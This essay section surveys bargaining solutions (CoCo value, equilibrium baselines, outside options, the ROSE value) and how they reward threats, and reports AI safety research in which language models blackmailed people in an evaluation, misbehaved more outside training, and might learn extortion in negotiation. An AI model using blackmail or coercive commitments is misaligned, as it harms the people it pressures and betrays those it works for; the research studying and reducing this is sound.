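Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains what helped. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehavior on three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also gave ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

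A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Training a model on scenarios close to a test can make its test score misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost stopped blackmailing. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who wants agents that don't extort therefore needs to test them in kinds of negotiation that their training didn't include.

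Kutasov and colleagues also asked why the earlier models had blackmailed people, which is the closest anyone has come to testing for a learned habit. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behavior. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had seldom covered agents that use tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Further training by reward did not bring the misbehavior back, and alignment kept improving.

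This is evidence against the idea that reward taught these models to blackmail, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if its developer rewarded it for the terms it negotiated. The learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to extort because extortion raised their scores, and a language model trained on negotiation results might do the same. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model under different bargaining rules, giving each copy a way to harm its partners, and counting unprompted threats in new situations.

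### Why greater abilities mean more possible threats

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe coercion and extortion as one way AI agents with different goals could end up in conflict. They argue that this could happen but do not measure how agents behave. They distinguish threats against people, such as revealing private information that AI surveillance tools have extracted, from threats against other AI systems, such as hacking a system to limit its resources.

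Surveillance widens the range of threats an agent can make by revealing secrets it can use as leverage. Alex could blackmail Kyle only because it had read everyone's email. Hacking abilities let an agent harm targets it otherwise could not, and Hammond and colleagues expect extortion to become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if defenses do not improve as quickly. Under the CoCo value, attacks that take fewer resources are also worth more as threats, unless the target can block them with few resources.

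Hammond and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that they neither use coercive tactics nor give in to them. An agent can bind itself to carry out a threat or to refuse all demands, so people need to decide which commitments to allow. Their proposals on commitment include keeping humans involved in decisions, limiting agents' power to bind themselves, and making agents more transparent to one another. They also suggest changing training data to make agents less vengeful or less inclined to see every interaction as a contest. The later work on blackmail gives some support to this idea, since stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail.

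They also suggest using principles such as bargaining solutions to help agents settle on one of several possible agreements. This could prevent breakdowns like those in the scheduling experiment, where each side held out for a different slot. But the solutions they cite, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, both reward threats. Agents that followed either one would have a reason to acquire the surveillance and hacking abilities that the report warns about.

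## The axiom that makes threats pay, and simple repairs

A bargaining solution that ignores threats has to break at least one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, because only the CoCo value satisfies them all. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor chose to drop action monotonicity, the axiom that giving a party an extra action never lowers its payoff.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) presents the axiom that restricting a player's strategies cannot make the game worth more to that player. The axiom sounds harmless, because a player can always leave an extra action unused. Nash relied on nearly the same one in 1953.

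### From a locked-in action to a payment

We can follow the proof by Kalai and Kalai on the three-option example. Alice can only pay, and Bob chooses among the selfish option ($10 for Alice, $41 for Bob), the joint-best option ($60 and $31) and the hostile option (−$100 and $40). The CoCo value gives Alice −$24.50 and Bob $115.50. Any other rule that satisfies the axioms must give Bob at least as much, for these reasons:

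1. Give Alice a button that ends the game with −$24.50 for her and $115.50 for Bob. These amounts add up to $91, which was already the largest total available. By action monotonicity, the button can't lower Alice's payoff, so it can't raise Bob's.
2. Take away all of Bob's options except the hostile one. By action monotonicity, this can't raise his payoff either.
3. Only two outcomes are left. Alice can do nothing, which leaves her with −$100 and Bob with $40, or she can press the button. Bob is $140 ahead in both cases, so the axioms require him to finish at least $140 ahead.
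4. The payoffs must also add up to $91. Bob therefore gets at least (91 + 140)/2 = $115.50.

Since neither change could have raised Bob's payoff, he must get at least $115.50 in the original game too. By the same argument, Alice must get at least −$24.50, and these amounts add up to the whole $91.

Diffractor accepts that it makes sense to pay someone whom nature has locked into a terrible action, but objects to the last step, which extends the payment to someone who has other options. Bob could take the selfish option, yet the axiom requires Alice to treat him at least as well as if he had no choice.

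### Chicken without a steering wheel

Diffractor's example of a driver without a steering wheel shows why we might doubt the axiom. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver pays the other $10. If both swerve, nothing happens. If neither swerves, they crash and lose $100 each.

If Ana's car never had a steering wheel, Ben's best response is to swerve, and she wins $10. If her car does have one, the drivers' positions are interchangeable, and a fair rule gives each of them $0. Ana is therefore $10 worse off when she is able to swerve.

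The CoCo value avoids this result by giving Ana $0 in both cases. When she can't swerve, Ben can still threaten to crash into her. A crash would hurt them equally, which is better for him in the contest over the difference between their payoffs than swerving, where he loses $10 and she gains $10. So Ana has to pay him $10 to swerve.

A reader of Diffractor's post replied that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight, and so do just as well as a driver without one. But if both drivers adopt that policy, they crash. The policy also works only if other drivers react to it as they would to a missing wheel. If Ben swerves for a car that can't turn but not for a driver who refuses to, having a steering wheel still costs Ana her $10.

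Whether extra options can hurt therefore depends on how other parties respond to commitments. Someone who never rewards a commitment to do harm has no reason to accept the axiom. But dropping it leaves open which rule to use instead, and the obvious candidates all have problems.

### A mediator or a law sets the disagreement point

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, distinguished bargaining with variable threats from bargaining with fixed threats. Threats are fixed if the situation itself determines what the parties get without an agreement. A mediator can fix the threats by announcing in advance which fallback will count. If the mediator picks the selfish option, Alice gets $30 and Bob gets $61, and no hostile option Bob acquires later can change that.

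Deciding who picks the fallback is difficult because the choice largely determines the outcome. A mediator who starts from $0 for each party would give them $45.50 each. One who thinks Alice is entitled to the joint-best option would give her $60 and Bob $31, but Bob would do better to walk away and take the $41 from the selfish option.

Starting from each party's maximin value leaves Alice slightly worse off than the CoCo value does, although it may look neutral. Her maximin value is −$100, since Bob could be hostile, and his is $41. Splitting the surplus from that baseline leaves her with −$25 and gives him $116. The baseline includes the harm Bob could do but not the $1 it would cost him.

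Even a sensible fallback has little effect if Bob can refuse to take part and expects Alice to give in once the mediator is gone.

A law can change what Bob expects by making the hostile option more expensive. That option does Alice $110 of harm and already costs Bob $1, so a fine of $109 is enough to make it worthless as a threat under the CoCo value. If Bob has to pay the money to Alice as compensation, $54.50 is enough, because each dollar adds to his cost and also reduces her loss. If the courts would catch him only half the time, both amounts double. Lawmakers also have to anticipate the kind of harm, which is difficult when someone has just invented it.

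### What each party would do for its own sake

Diffractor proposes a baseline that needs no mediator, with a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, so each party's fallback would be its best response to the other's, rather than something chosen because the other side fears it. If talks failed, both parties would still want to carry out their fallbacks, whereas a party that had chosen a threat under the CoCo value would wish it had chosen something else.

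In the three-option example, Bob would choose the selfish option for his own sake, so Alice gets $30 and Bob gets $61, as if the hostile option did not exist.

This baseline also ensures that bargaining leaves nobody worse off than the equilibrium would, which Nash's variable-threat solution does not. In an example from Treutlein, two players get 3 each in equilibrium, but one can cut the other's payoff by 6 by giving up 1 of its own. With that threat as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatened player only 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each player 4. Treutlein adds that rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, in which case a threat is the wrong baseline for measuring the gains from a deal.

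### A slight taste for harm

The protection disappears if the hostile option pays Bob slightly more, say $41.01 instead of $40. He would then choose it for his own sake, so the disagreement point moves from (10, 41) to (−100, 41.01). Splitting the surplus of about $150 equally leaves Alice with about −$25 and Bob with about $116, which is the same result the CoCo value gives.

The rule is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the result. If the hostile option's value to Bob rises from $40.99 to $41.01, Alice loses $55. She may not be able to tell which amount is right, so Bob also has a strong reason to exaggerate the value.

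He could arrange the change himself by having a friend promise him $1.01 for carrying out the hostile option. The friend would know that Alice will always settle first, so the money will never be due. For an AI agent, a developer could add a small reward for harm during training, as in the example of the agent that enjoys breaking windows.

A commenter on Diffractor's post noticed that an equilibrium baseline gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. The commenter did not consider this a very strong objection, because the CoCo value does not reward honest reports of preferences either. But the incentive can be much larger under the equilibrium baseline. Raising Bob's payoff from the hostile option by $1.01 earns him $55 under that baseline, compared with about 50 cents under the CoCo value.

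Alice could undo the change by promising Bob two cents if he takes the selfish option, which would make it his favorite again. The ROSE value uses small conditional payments like this one.

### Too many equilibria

Many games have several equilibria, and the parties will disagree about which one should be the baseline. In Chicken, one equilibrium has Ana going straight and Ben swerving, and another has the reverse. Both already give the largest total payoff, so there is no surplus to split, and the choice of baseline determines who wins.

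Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, which are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria and let the parties follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. If the light shows one driver green and the other red, neither gains by disobeying. A light that favors each driver half the time gives both an average of $0, which seems fair. But a light that favored Ana 90% of the time would also be an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to reject it.

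One commenter suggested that the parties bargain over the fallback, then over the fallback for that negotiation, and so on. If each round narrows the range of possible results, the parties may soon care so little about the remaining difference that they would settle it with a coin flip. Nobody has shown that the range always narrows.

With three or more parties, it is also unclear what to assume about groups when defining the equilibrium. Treutlein gives an example in which three players who each pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players can get 8 each by working together on a goal they share, which leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third its equilibrium payoff of 15. The third player got 15 only because the other two did not cooperate, and they have no reason to preserve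 that payoff.

Treutlein suggests a different baseline, the best payoff a player could get if the others formed whatever groups were worst for it. The groups may pursue their members' interests efficiently but may not do harm for its own sake. In the example, this lowers the third player's disagreement payoff to 5. The Nash solution would then give the three players 7, 7 and 11, so the first two could still do better by leaving.

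### Outside options as limits

The rules so far give each party its fallback plus a share of the surplus. Another approach uses what a party could get by walking away only as a minimum for its payoff. It distinguishes an impasse, in which the parties are still talking but haven't agreed, from an outside option, which a party takes by ending the talks and going elsewhere.

On this approach, the parties split what they gain by ending the impasse, and an outside option matters only if someone would otherwise leave to take it. Suppose that Aruna and Mohan get nothing while they haggle over the house, and that an even split would give each of them £10,000. If Mohan could make £7,000 by buying another house, the split stays the same, because he prefers the £10,000. If he could make £12,000 elsewhere, Aruna has to give him £12,000 of the £20,000 total and keeps £8,000.

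*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) traces this view to Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who supported it in 1989 with experiments and a model of alternating offers. They argued that a threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better for the person making it than staying, so an outside option worth less than the proposed deal gives no leverage.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both get nothing during an impasse. An even split of the $91 gives each of them $45.50. Bob could get $41 by leaving and acting selfishly, or $40 by leaving and being hostile, and neither is worth more than the deal. The table compares Alice's payoff under this rule and the others as Bob's payoff from the hostile option rises:

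| Hostile option pays Bob | CoCo value | Fallback fixed at the selfish option | Equilibrium baseline | Outside options as limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −$24.50 | $30 | $30 | $45.50 |
| $41.01 | About −$25 | $30 | About −$25 | $45.50 |
| $50 | −$29.50 | $30 | −$29.50 | $41 |

When outside options act as limits, Bob gains nothing from a slight preference for harming Alice. If he comes to value the hostile option at $50, Alice has to match that, but the harm she would suffer still doesn't affect the amount.

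Ray and Vohra extend this treatment to groups that might leave together. Their solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, among the outcomes that no group would leave. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol can make $100 together, Ana and Ben can make $80 without Carol, and no other group can make anything. Ana and Ben would reject equal shares, since they could leave and get $40 each. But they leave only if both gain, so giving one of them $40 is enough to keep them, and the remaining two people get $30 each. The Shapley value, which pays people for what they add to every group, would give Carol less than $7.

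Ray and Vohra derive this result from versions of Nash's axioms and a new one, the expansion axiom. Suppose a rule may choose outcome x when the only alternative is y, and no group would leave either outcome. The axiom requires that, for at least one way of scaling up everyone's payoffs in both outcomes without changing the groups' threats, the rule may still choose x.

A rule that subtracts group threats can fail this test. In one of their examples, the outcomes are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the first two players could get an average of 1 each by leaving together. Subtracting those amounts gives products of 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the outcomes tie. After any scaling up, the second outcome has the larger product.

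In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025, revised version) interpret the solution as a "pragmatic ethic" in which the parties move as close to equal payoffs as they can without causing anyone to leave.

Ray and Vohra define a threat only as what a group could get for its own members by leaving, whatever happens to everyone else, so their work does not directly cover threats like Bob's. The revised version lets one group's actions affect another, and a group that leaves can then ruin an agreement even if nobody means any harm. In one example, three identical countries would get about 3.46 each if they all cooperated to cut pollution. A country that left would get about 3.50, because the other two would still benefit from cooperating with each other. The full agreement cannot give all three that much, so it collapses, and their total payoff drops from about 10.4 to 9.3.

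The rule still subtracts each side's payoff during the impasse, so the result depends on what happens while they negotiate. If Bob can act selfishly during the talks, the impasse is worth $10 to Alice and $41 to him, and he gets $61 instead of $45.50. If he has already taken the hostile option and will stop only when they reach a deal, the impasse is worth −$100 to Alice and $40 to him, and Alice again gets −$24.50. Someone who locks a company's files and then offers to sell the key is in the same position as Bob. Treating outside options as limits removes the reward for threatening to do harm after the talks fail, but Bob still has a reason to start the harm before the talks begin.

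## The ROSE value, a rule built to resist threats

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the equilibrium baseline as only a partial fix and tells readers to treat the problem as open. In the next post, Diffractor proposed a different rule, the ROSE value. Bob's hostile option doesn't affect the ROSE value, which hardly changes if he comes to like that option slightly. ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, which describes how the rule works when both parties can act.

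### Free buttons that must not matter

A rule is threat-resistant if adding a certain set of buttons to any game never changes the payoff it gives any player. Each player gets one button for every player in the game. Player i's button for player j destroys any amount of j's payoff, from zero up to a fixed limit Dᵢⱼ. Player i can press it alongside any ordinary action, and pressing it does not otherwise lower i's own payoff. The payoffs must stay the same whatever the limits are, even if one player can destroy a lot and another can destroy nothing. The CoCo value fails this test.

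The test covers only harm that the threatener is indifferent to, so Diffractor also wants the rule to be continuous. Under a continuous rule, if Bob starts to slightly enjoy harming Alice, a small payment is enough to cancel the change. The equilibrium baseline can ignore free buttons, but it isn't continuous, which is why a two-cent change cost Alice $55.

### When one side can only pay

Suppose Alice can do nothing except pay Bob. The ROSE value gives Bob the most he could get without any payment, and gives Alice the rest of the largest total the two could get together.

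In the three-option example, Bob gets $41 from the selfish option, $31 from the joint-best option and $40 from the hostile one. His ROSE value is therefore $41, and Alice's is the remaining $50 of the joint-best option's $91 total. She promises him $10, plus a cent to break the tie, if he takes the joint-best option. Removing the hostile option would not change either value. If the hostile option paid him $41.01 instead of $40, he would get $41.01 and she would get $49.99.

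This bargain is hard on Bob, who gets none of the $40 that the joint-best option adds to their total compared with the selfish one. For the same reason, the baker gets only a cent for his loaf.

Diffractor proved that no other rule for this case satisfies five axioms:

- Each party gets at least its maximin value.
- The rule is threat-resistant.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
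- The payoffs add up to the largest total available.
- Bob never loses by gaining an extra action.

The last one is action monotonicity, but only for Bob. The CoCo value satisfies all of these axioms except threat resistance. In the three-option example, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose Bob has only the joint-best option and a special button that gives Alice $50 and himself $41. Alice is sure of at least $50 whatever he does, and he can guarantee himself $41. These amounts add up to $91, so the first axiom leaves no other result.
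2. Now let Bob destroy any amount of either party's payoff for free. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
3. Add the selfish and hostile options. Bob could already produce both outcomes. He gets the selfish one by pressing the special button and destroying $40 of Alice's payoff, and the hostile one by destroying $150 of hers and $1 of his own. Both options are duplicates, so the result stays the same.
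4. Take away the special button and the power to destroy, which leaves Bob with his three original options. Losing actions can't raise his payoff above $41, and he can still guarantee himself $41 by being selfish. He therefore gets exactly $41, and Alice gets the other $50.

*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that leads to the same split. Two people must choose among several options. The first person puts a price on each option, and the prices must add up to zero. The second person can either accept the prices and pay the price of the option they choose, or reject the prices and choose an option for free.

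Alice could set a price of −$10 for the joint-best option and $5 for each of the others. Bob would then get $41 from the joint-best option, $36 from the selfish one and $35 from the hostile one, so he couldn't do better by choosing another option or by rejecting her prices. Funaki and colleagues prove that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the person who chooses gets their highest possible payoff and the person who sets the prices gets the rest. They also report a high rate of efficient choices in an earlier experiment with two people and two options.

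### When both sides can act

For two parties who can both act, the ROSE value depends on how much surplus each could extract by moving first. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy. Bob could respond in the way that is best for him, or in the way that gives the largest total. If she pays him just enough to do the second, she keeps

(largest total Bob can produce in response) − (most Bob can get for himself in response).

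Call the highest value of this difference, over all her strategies, E_A, and define E_B in the same way for Bob. If T is the largest total in the whole game, the ROSE values are

Alice: (T + E_A − E_B)/2

Bob: (T − E_A + E_B)/2

These formulas have the same form as the CoCo value but replace the contest over payoffs with the difference in extractable surplus. A button that destroys $40 of Bob's payoff lowers both terms of Alice's difference by $40, so the button doesn't help her.

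The formulas average the two outcomes of an imagined coin toss for who moves first. If Alice wins the toss, she can secure E_A. Bob then promises her E_A plus a cent if they both do what is best overall, and he keeps the remaining T − E_A. If Bob wins, he gets E_B and Alice gets T − E_B.

The hot-dog sellers show how the rule works in ordinary competition. If Alice moves first, she goes to the beach. Bob would then make $50 wherever he went, so she can send him to the airport for a token payment and keep $200 of the $250 total. If Bob moves first, he goes to the beach. Alice would then make $100 wherever she went, so he can send her to the airport for a token payment and make $100 himself. The ROSE value gives Alice (250 + 200 − 100)/2 = $175 and Bob the remaining $75. To reach that split, she sells at the beach and pays him $25 to stay away, half of what she would pay under the CoCo value.

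The party that moves second sees the odds the first mover has chosen, but not the outcome of any random choice. Alex Mennen suggested a game that shows why this matters. Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Bob pays Alice $1 if the calls match, and she pays him $1 if they don't. Alice can instead pass and collect 50 cents. If the second mover could see the first mover's call, Alice would get 50 cents by moving first and $1 by moving second, an average of 75 cents. But she can guarantee herself only 50 cents in the real game, so the rule would leave Bob worse off than his maximin value.

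The first mover commits to an action, not to a policy for responding to the other party. Diffractor imposed this limit because allowing policies would lead to an endless contest. Bob could choose a policy that rewards Alice for a first move that suits him, she could choose a policy for responding to his policy, and so on. At the higher levels, both would converge on a policy of hurting the other as much as possible unless the other gives in.

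The ROSE value violates action monotonicity, as intended. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone pays the other $10. Ana gets $10 if her car has no steering wheel. If it has one, the drivers' positions are interchangeable and their largest possible combined payoff is $0, so each gets $0.

The violation can also hurt the target of a threat. In Kalai and Kalai's proof, Alice has a button that ends the game with −$24.50 for her and $115.50 for Bob. Adding this button to the three-option example lowers her ROSE value from $50 to $12.75, even though she doesn't have to use it. Without the button, Bob's hostile option is useless to him when he moves first, because it destroys the surplus he wants to extract. If Alice has the button, she would respond to the hostile option by pressing it, which restores the total to $91 and raises the amount Bob can extract from $41 to $115.50.

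### The bomb that wants a dollar

Harsanyi's method is the obvious way to extend the ROSE value to larger groups, but it can give a player less than its maximin value. The method treats each coalition and its opponents as two players and then applies the Shapley value.

In a small version of Diffractor's example, Ana and Ben live in a house worth $100 to each of them. The third player is a bomb, which gets $0 if it explodes and −$1 if it doesn't. An explosion would leave Ana and Ben with nothing, so they should give the bomb a dollar.

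The extension gives the bomb a payoff of about −33 cents, which means Ana and Ben pay it only 67 cents. This is because whichever team includes the bomb has to cover its $1 cost. If the bomb joins Ana's team, with Ben alone on the other side, her team takes over a cost that Ben's team would otherwise have paid, so the bomb's contribution is −$1. If the bomb joins first or last, its contribution is $0. The average of the three cases is −33 cents, and with nine residents it would be −80 cents. Since the bomb can get $0 by exploding, it explodes.

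Diffractor's solution is to stop dividing the players into two teams and put all of them in one random order. Suppose the players move in the order 1, 2, …, n. Let V(a:b) be the amount that players a through b can secure together, given what the players before b have done. We calculate it backward from the last player:

- If b is the last player, V(a:b) is the largest total payoff for players a through b that player b can produce.
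- Otherwise, V(a:b) is the largest value of V(a:b+1) − V(b+1:b+1) that player b can produce.

In the second case, the group brings in the next player and gives that player what it could have secured alone. Player b's payoff for this order is the most that players 1 through b can secure, minus the most that players 1 through b − 1 can secure. The ROSE value is the average of these payoffs over all possible orders. With two players, it matches the earlier formulas.

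Under this definition, the bomb gets exactly $0 in every order. Ana and Ben each pay 50 cents and end up with $99.50.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of players, and ten players can move in 3,628,800 orders. Sampling the orders would give an estimate, but Diffractor did not have an efficient way to calculate the payoffs for even one order.

### What is proved and what is open

The table summarizes the known properties of the ROSE value for any number of players, except where it says otherwise:

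| Property | Status |
|---|---|
| The payoffs add up to the largest total | Proved |
| Each player gets at least its maximin value | Proved |
| No player gets more than its highest payoff in the original game, before any payments | Proved |
| Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the result | Proved, but the guarantee probably weakens quickly as players are added |
| Duplicate actions and free destruction buttons change nothing | Proved |
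| Treating gifts of money as moves in the game changes nothing | Proved |
| Players in identical positions get equal payoffs | Proved |
| If the players play two unrelated games side by side, their values add up | Proved |
| An extra action never lowers a player's payoff | False in general, but true for whoever moves first in a given order |
| A player that gets more than another in every outcome also ends up with more | Not proved |
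| No other rule satisfies a natural set of axioms | Proved when one of two players can only pay |
| A solution always exists when players have no common currency | Not proved |

Diffractor later found a uniqueness proof for two players who can both act, but was not entirely satisfied with the axioms it needs.

The last row is about Harsanyi's method of exchange rates, with the ROSE value as the rule applied in the imaginary currency. Diffractor proved that a solution always exists on the efficient frontier if the rule meets six conditions, of which the ROSE value meets five.

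The ROSE value fails the condition that a player who can help others must earn a positive amount of currency, even if its own payoffs convert into almost none. That amount would be enormous in such a player's own units, which lets the proof rule out these extreme points. Under the ROSE value, others pay a helper only the minimum that makes it willing to help, and that minimum approaches zero as the exchange rate does. Diffractor hopes a more refined version of the proof will work.

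### Flipping a coin for who decides

The same method gives a solution to ordinary bargaining problems. It uses the parties' aspiration payoffs, the most each could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. At a ROSE solution, both parties fall short of these by the same amount, measured at the exchange rate for that point. If the aspiration payoffs are M₁ and M₂ and the exchange rates are w₁ and w₂, then

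w₁(M₁ − x₁) = w₂(M₂ − x₂).

The disagreement point matters only if it changes an aspiration payoff. When Ana and Ben divide $100 and neither can pay more than that, each could get at most $100 however much Ana can harm Ben, so the split is always 50/50. The Nash solution gives Ana everything once she can do $100 of harm to Ben. As Diffractor puts it, two parties who have settled on a deal shouldn't change it on learning that sharks will eat them if they disagree.

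This protection disappears if Ben can use his own money as part of the deal. Ana's ability to do $40 of harm then raises her aspiration payoff to $140, and the split is 70/30 again.

Every ROSE solution is also at least as good for both parties as the average result of a simple alternative, in which they flip a coin and the winner picks any outcome the loser would accept over no deal. In a ROSE solution, both parties fall short of their aspiration payoffs by the same amount, k. If Ana wins the flip, she gains k compared with the ROSE solution, and Ben loses at least k because no outcome has a larger total at these exchange rates. If Ben wins, he gains k. On average he does no better than at the ROSE solution, and the same is true for Ana.

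The Nash solution doesn't always pass this test. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives an example in which the first player can get at most 1, and the second can get 1 minus half of the first player's payoff. The disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1), and the Nash solution is (1, 0.5). A coin flip between (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) would give the players (0.6, 0.7) on average, which is also the ROSE solution. The second player would rather flip the coin than accept the Nash solution, because 0.7 is more than 0.5.

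*Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) reports that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both at least as good as a coin flip, but it uses a coin flip that treats the loser differently. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* defines this version, in which the loser gets only its disagreement payoff. That lowers the average in the example to (0.6, 0.5), which the Nash solution matches or beats for both players. In Diffractor's version, the winner takes its favorite outcome but has no reason to hurt the loser, so the coin flip is harder to match.

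A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose among three plans and can't pay each other. The first gives Ana 100 and Ben nothing, the second gives Ben 100 and Ana nothing, and the third gives each of them 80. They can also agree on a lottery between plans, and both get nothing if they disagree. The third plan is a ROSE solution. So are the lottery that gives Ana 50 and Ben 87.5 on average and the one that gives Ana 87.5 and Ben 50. Ana prefers the second lottery and Ben the first, so they still have to bargain over which solution to choose.

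Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain over which solution to use, and bargain again if that also has several solutions. Each round should raise the minimum that both parties can expect, until the remaining differences are tiny. Harsanyi had the same idea for his own solution. In the example, the worst ROSE solution gives a party 50 in the first round. Using that as the new disagreement payoff raises the minimum to about 69 in the second round and 76 in the third, and further rounds bring it closer to 80. Diffractor has not proved that this always works.

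*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) describes a related procedure that does always lead to a single answer. If the parties can't agree, they flip a coin, and the winner chooses an outcome but may not deprive the loser of anything for no benefit. Neither party will accept less than it would get on average from the coin flip, so we can discard any outcome that gives either party less than that. Each repetition of this argument at least halves the remaining range, until only one outcome is left. In the example with three plans, this procedure raises the minimum in the same steps of 50, 69 and 76.

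### Threats that depend on the response

The destruction buttons do the same damage whatever the other party does, whereas someone making a real threat does harm only if the target refuses. The ROSE value offers less protection against this conditional harm.

Suppose Bob chooses between b₁, which gives Alice $0 and Bob $100, and b₂, which gives Alice $60 and Bob $30. Alice can do nothing except pay, so her ROSE and CoCo values are both $0.

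Now suppose Alice gains an action that cuts Bob's payoff from b₁ to $0 and leaves b₂ unchanged. If she moves first and uses it, Bob's best response is b₂, which gives her $60. Bob would rather have b₁ without the cut, so he pays her $60 to leave the new action unused, and keeps $40. If Bob moves first, he takes b₁, and Alice gains nothing by hurting him, so he gets $100 and she gets $0. Averaging the two cases gives ROSE values of $30 for Alice and $70 for Bob. Alice's CoCo value rises to $50.

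The table shows what Alice gets if her action does a different amount of damage to b₁:

| Bob's payoff from b₁ if Alice uses her action | Alice's ROSE value | Alice's CoCo value |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (no harm) | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | $15 | $20 |
| $30 | $30 | $35 |
| $0 | $30 | $50 |
| −$30 | $30 | $65 |
| −$900 | $30 | $65 |

Alice's ROSE value stops rising once the action does enough damage to make Bob choose b₂, because more damage can't get her more than the $60 she receives from that option. Her CoCo value keeps rising until b₂ becomes Bob's best choice in the contest too. Diffractor concludes that threats still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value, but that the benefit is proportional to what the threatener gets from the other side's response, not to the harm.

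If both sides develop threats of this kind, each gets its favorite outcome when it moves first, so the result resembles flipping a coin to choose who decides. Here, a coin flip would give Alice $30 and Bob $65 on average. The ROSE value gives Bob $5 more because it also maximizes the total payoff.

The ROSE value limits what a player can gain from threats only if payments are kept separate from the actions that trigger harm. Suppose Bob, in the three-option example, can install a device that takes the joint-best option if Alice pays him $160 and the hostile option if she doesn't. Alice gets −$100 either way, so Bob can extract 91 + 100 = $191 by moving first. His ROSE value rises from $41 to (91 + 191 − 50)/2 = $116, and Alice's falls from $50 to −$25. She would be slightly better off under the CoCo value, which gives her −$24.50.

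Doubling the harm would now increase what Bob could demand, just as it does under the CoCo value. Diffractor tried to avoid this problem by letting the first mover commit only to actions. With the device, however, the formula treats a policy of punishing refusal as a single action, so the problem returns. A software agent that can bind itself to such a policy could therefore still profit from extortion under this rule.

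### Later work and learning agents

In a comment on the post, Diffractor described a possible replacement meant to handle conditional threats, but it turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then reported a second candidate that provably avoided the problem but still needed a lot of work. That candidate does not seem to have been published, and the posts that followed were mostly about decision theory and other mathematics. A reader has suggested variants of the ROSE value, including one in which part of every payment is lost, but has not worked them out.

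Diffractor also leaves open whether the rule can cover parties with private information, as the CoCo value does, and whether it follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. The second question matters because the calculation includes a coin toss for who moves first, and real negotiators don't toss a coin before they make threats. A party that can reliably commit first has little reason to accept the average.

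There also appears to be no learning algorithm based on the ROSE value. The CoCo value has several, including the methods of Chen and colleagues, and an algorithm for the ROSE value could use the same kind of payments between agents. With two agents and a short list of actions, a computer can find each agent's extractable surplus by solving one standard optimization problem for each possible response. It is harder to establish whether the estimates would converge during training. The proof for Coco-Q relies on the difference between the agents' values following the update for a zero-sum game, a property the ROSE value lacks.

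If such an algorithm worked, its agents would have no reason to acquire ways of harming others that they could only use regardless of what the others did. They would still gain from learning to harm others specifically for responses they wanted to discourage, and an experimenter would need to test for both behaviors.

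## How an agent can answer a threat without rewarding it

A bargaining rule that ignores threats helps only if both parties follow it. If an agent's counterpart threatens it anyway, the agent has to choose how to respond. Giving in is often better for the agent than suffering the harm, but if others expect it to give in, they have a reason to threaten it.

### Refusing every threat

The simplest policy is never to give in. In an earlier example, Ana says she will spend $5 to cause Ben $60 of harm unless he gives her $40. If she expects him to pay, the threat earns her $40. If she knows he will refuse, she can only back down or lose $5, so she has no reason to threaten him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly about not giving in because giving in encourages others to extort them too.

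A policy of ignoring threats has to hold even when refusing is disastrous. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island. One has a bomb and forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The bomber always carries out threats, but never makes one that seems likely to backfire. The victim can therefore escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the bomber forgets about this change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore that one. However, a policy of ignoring only minor threats would not have freed the victim.

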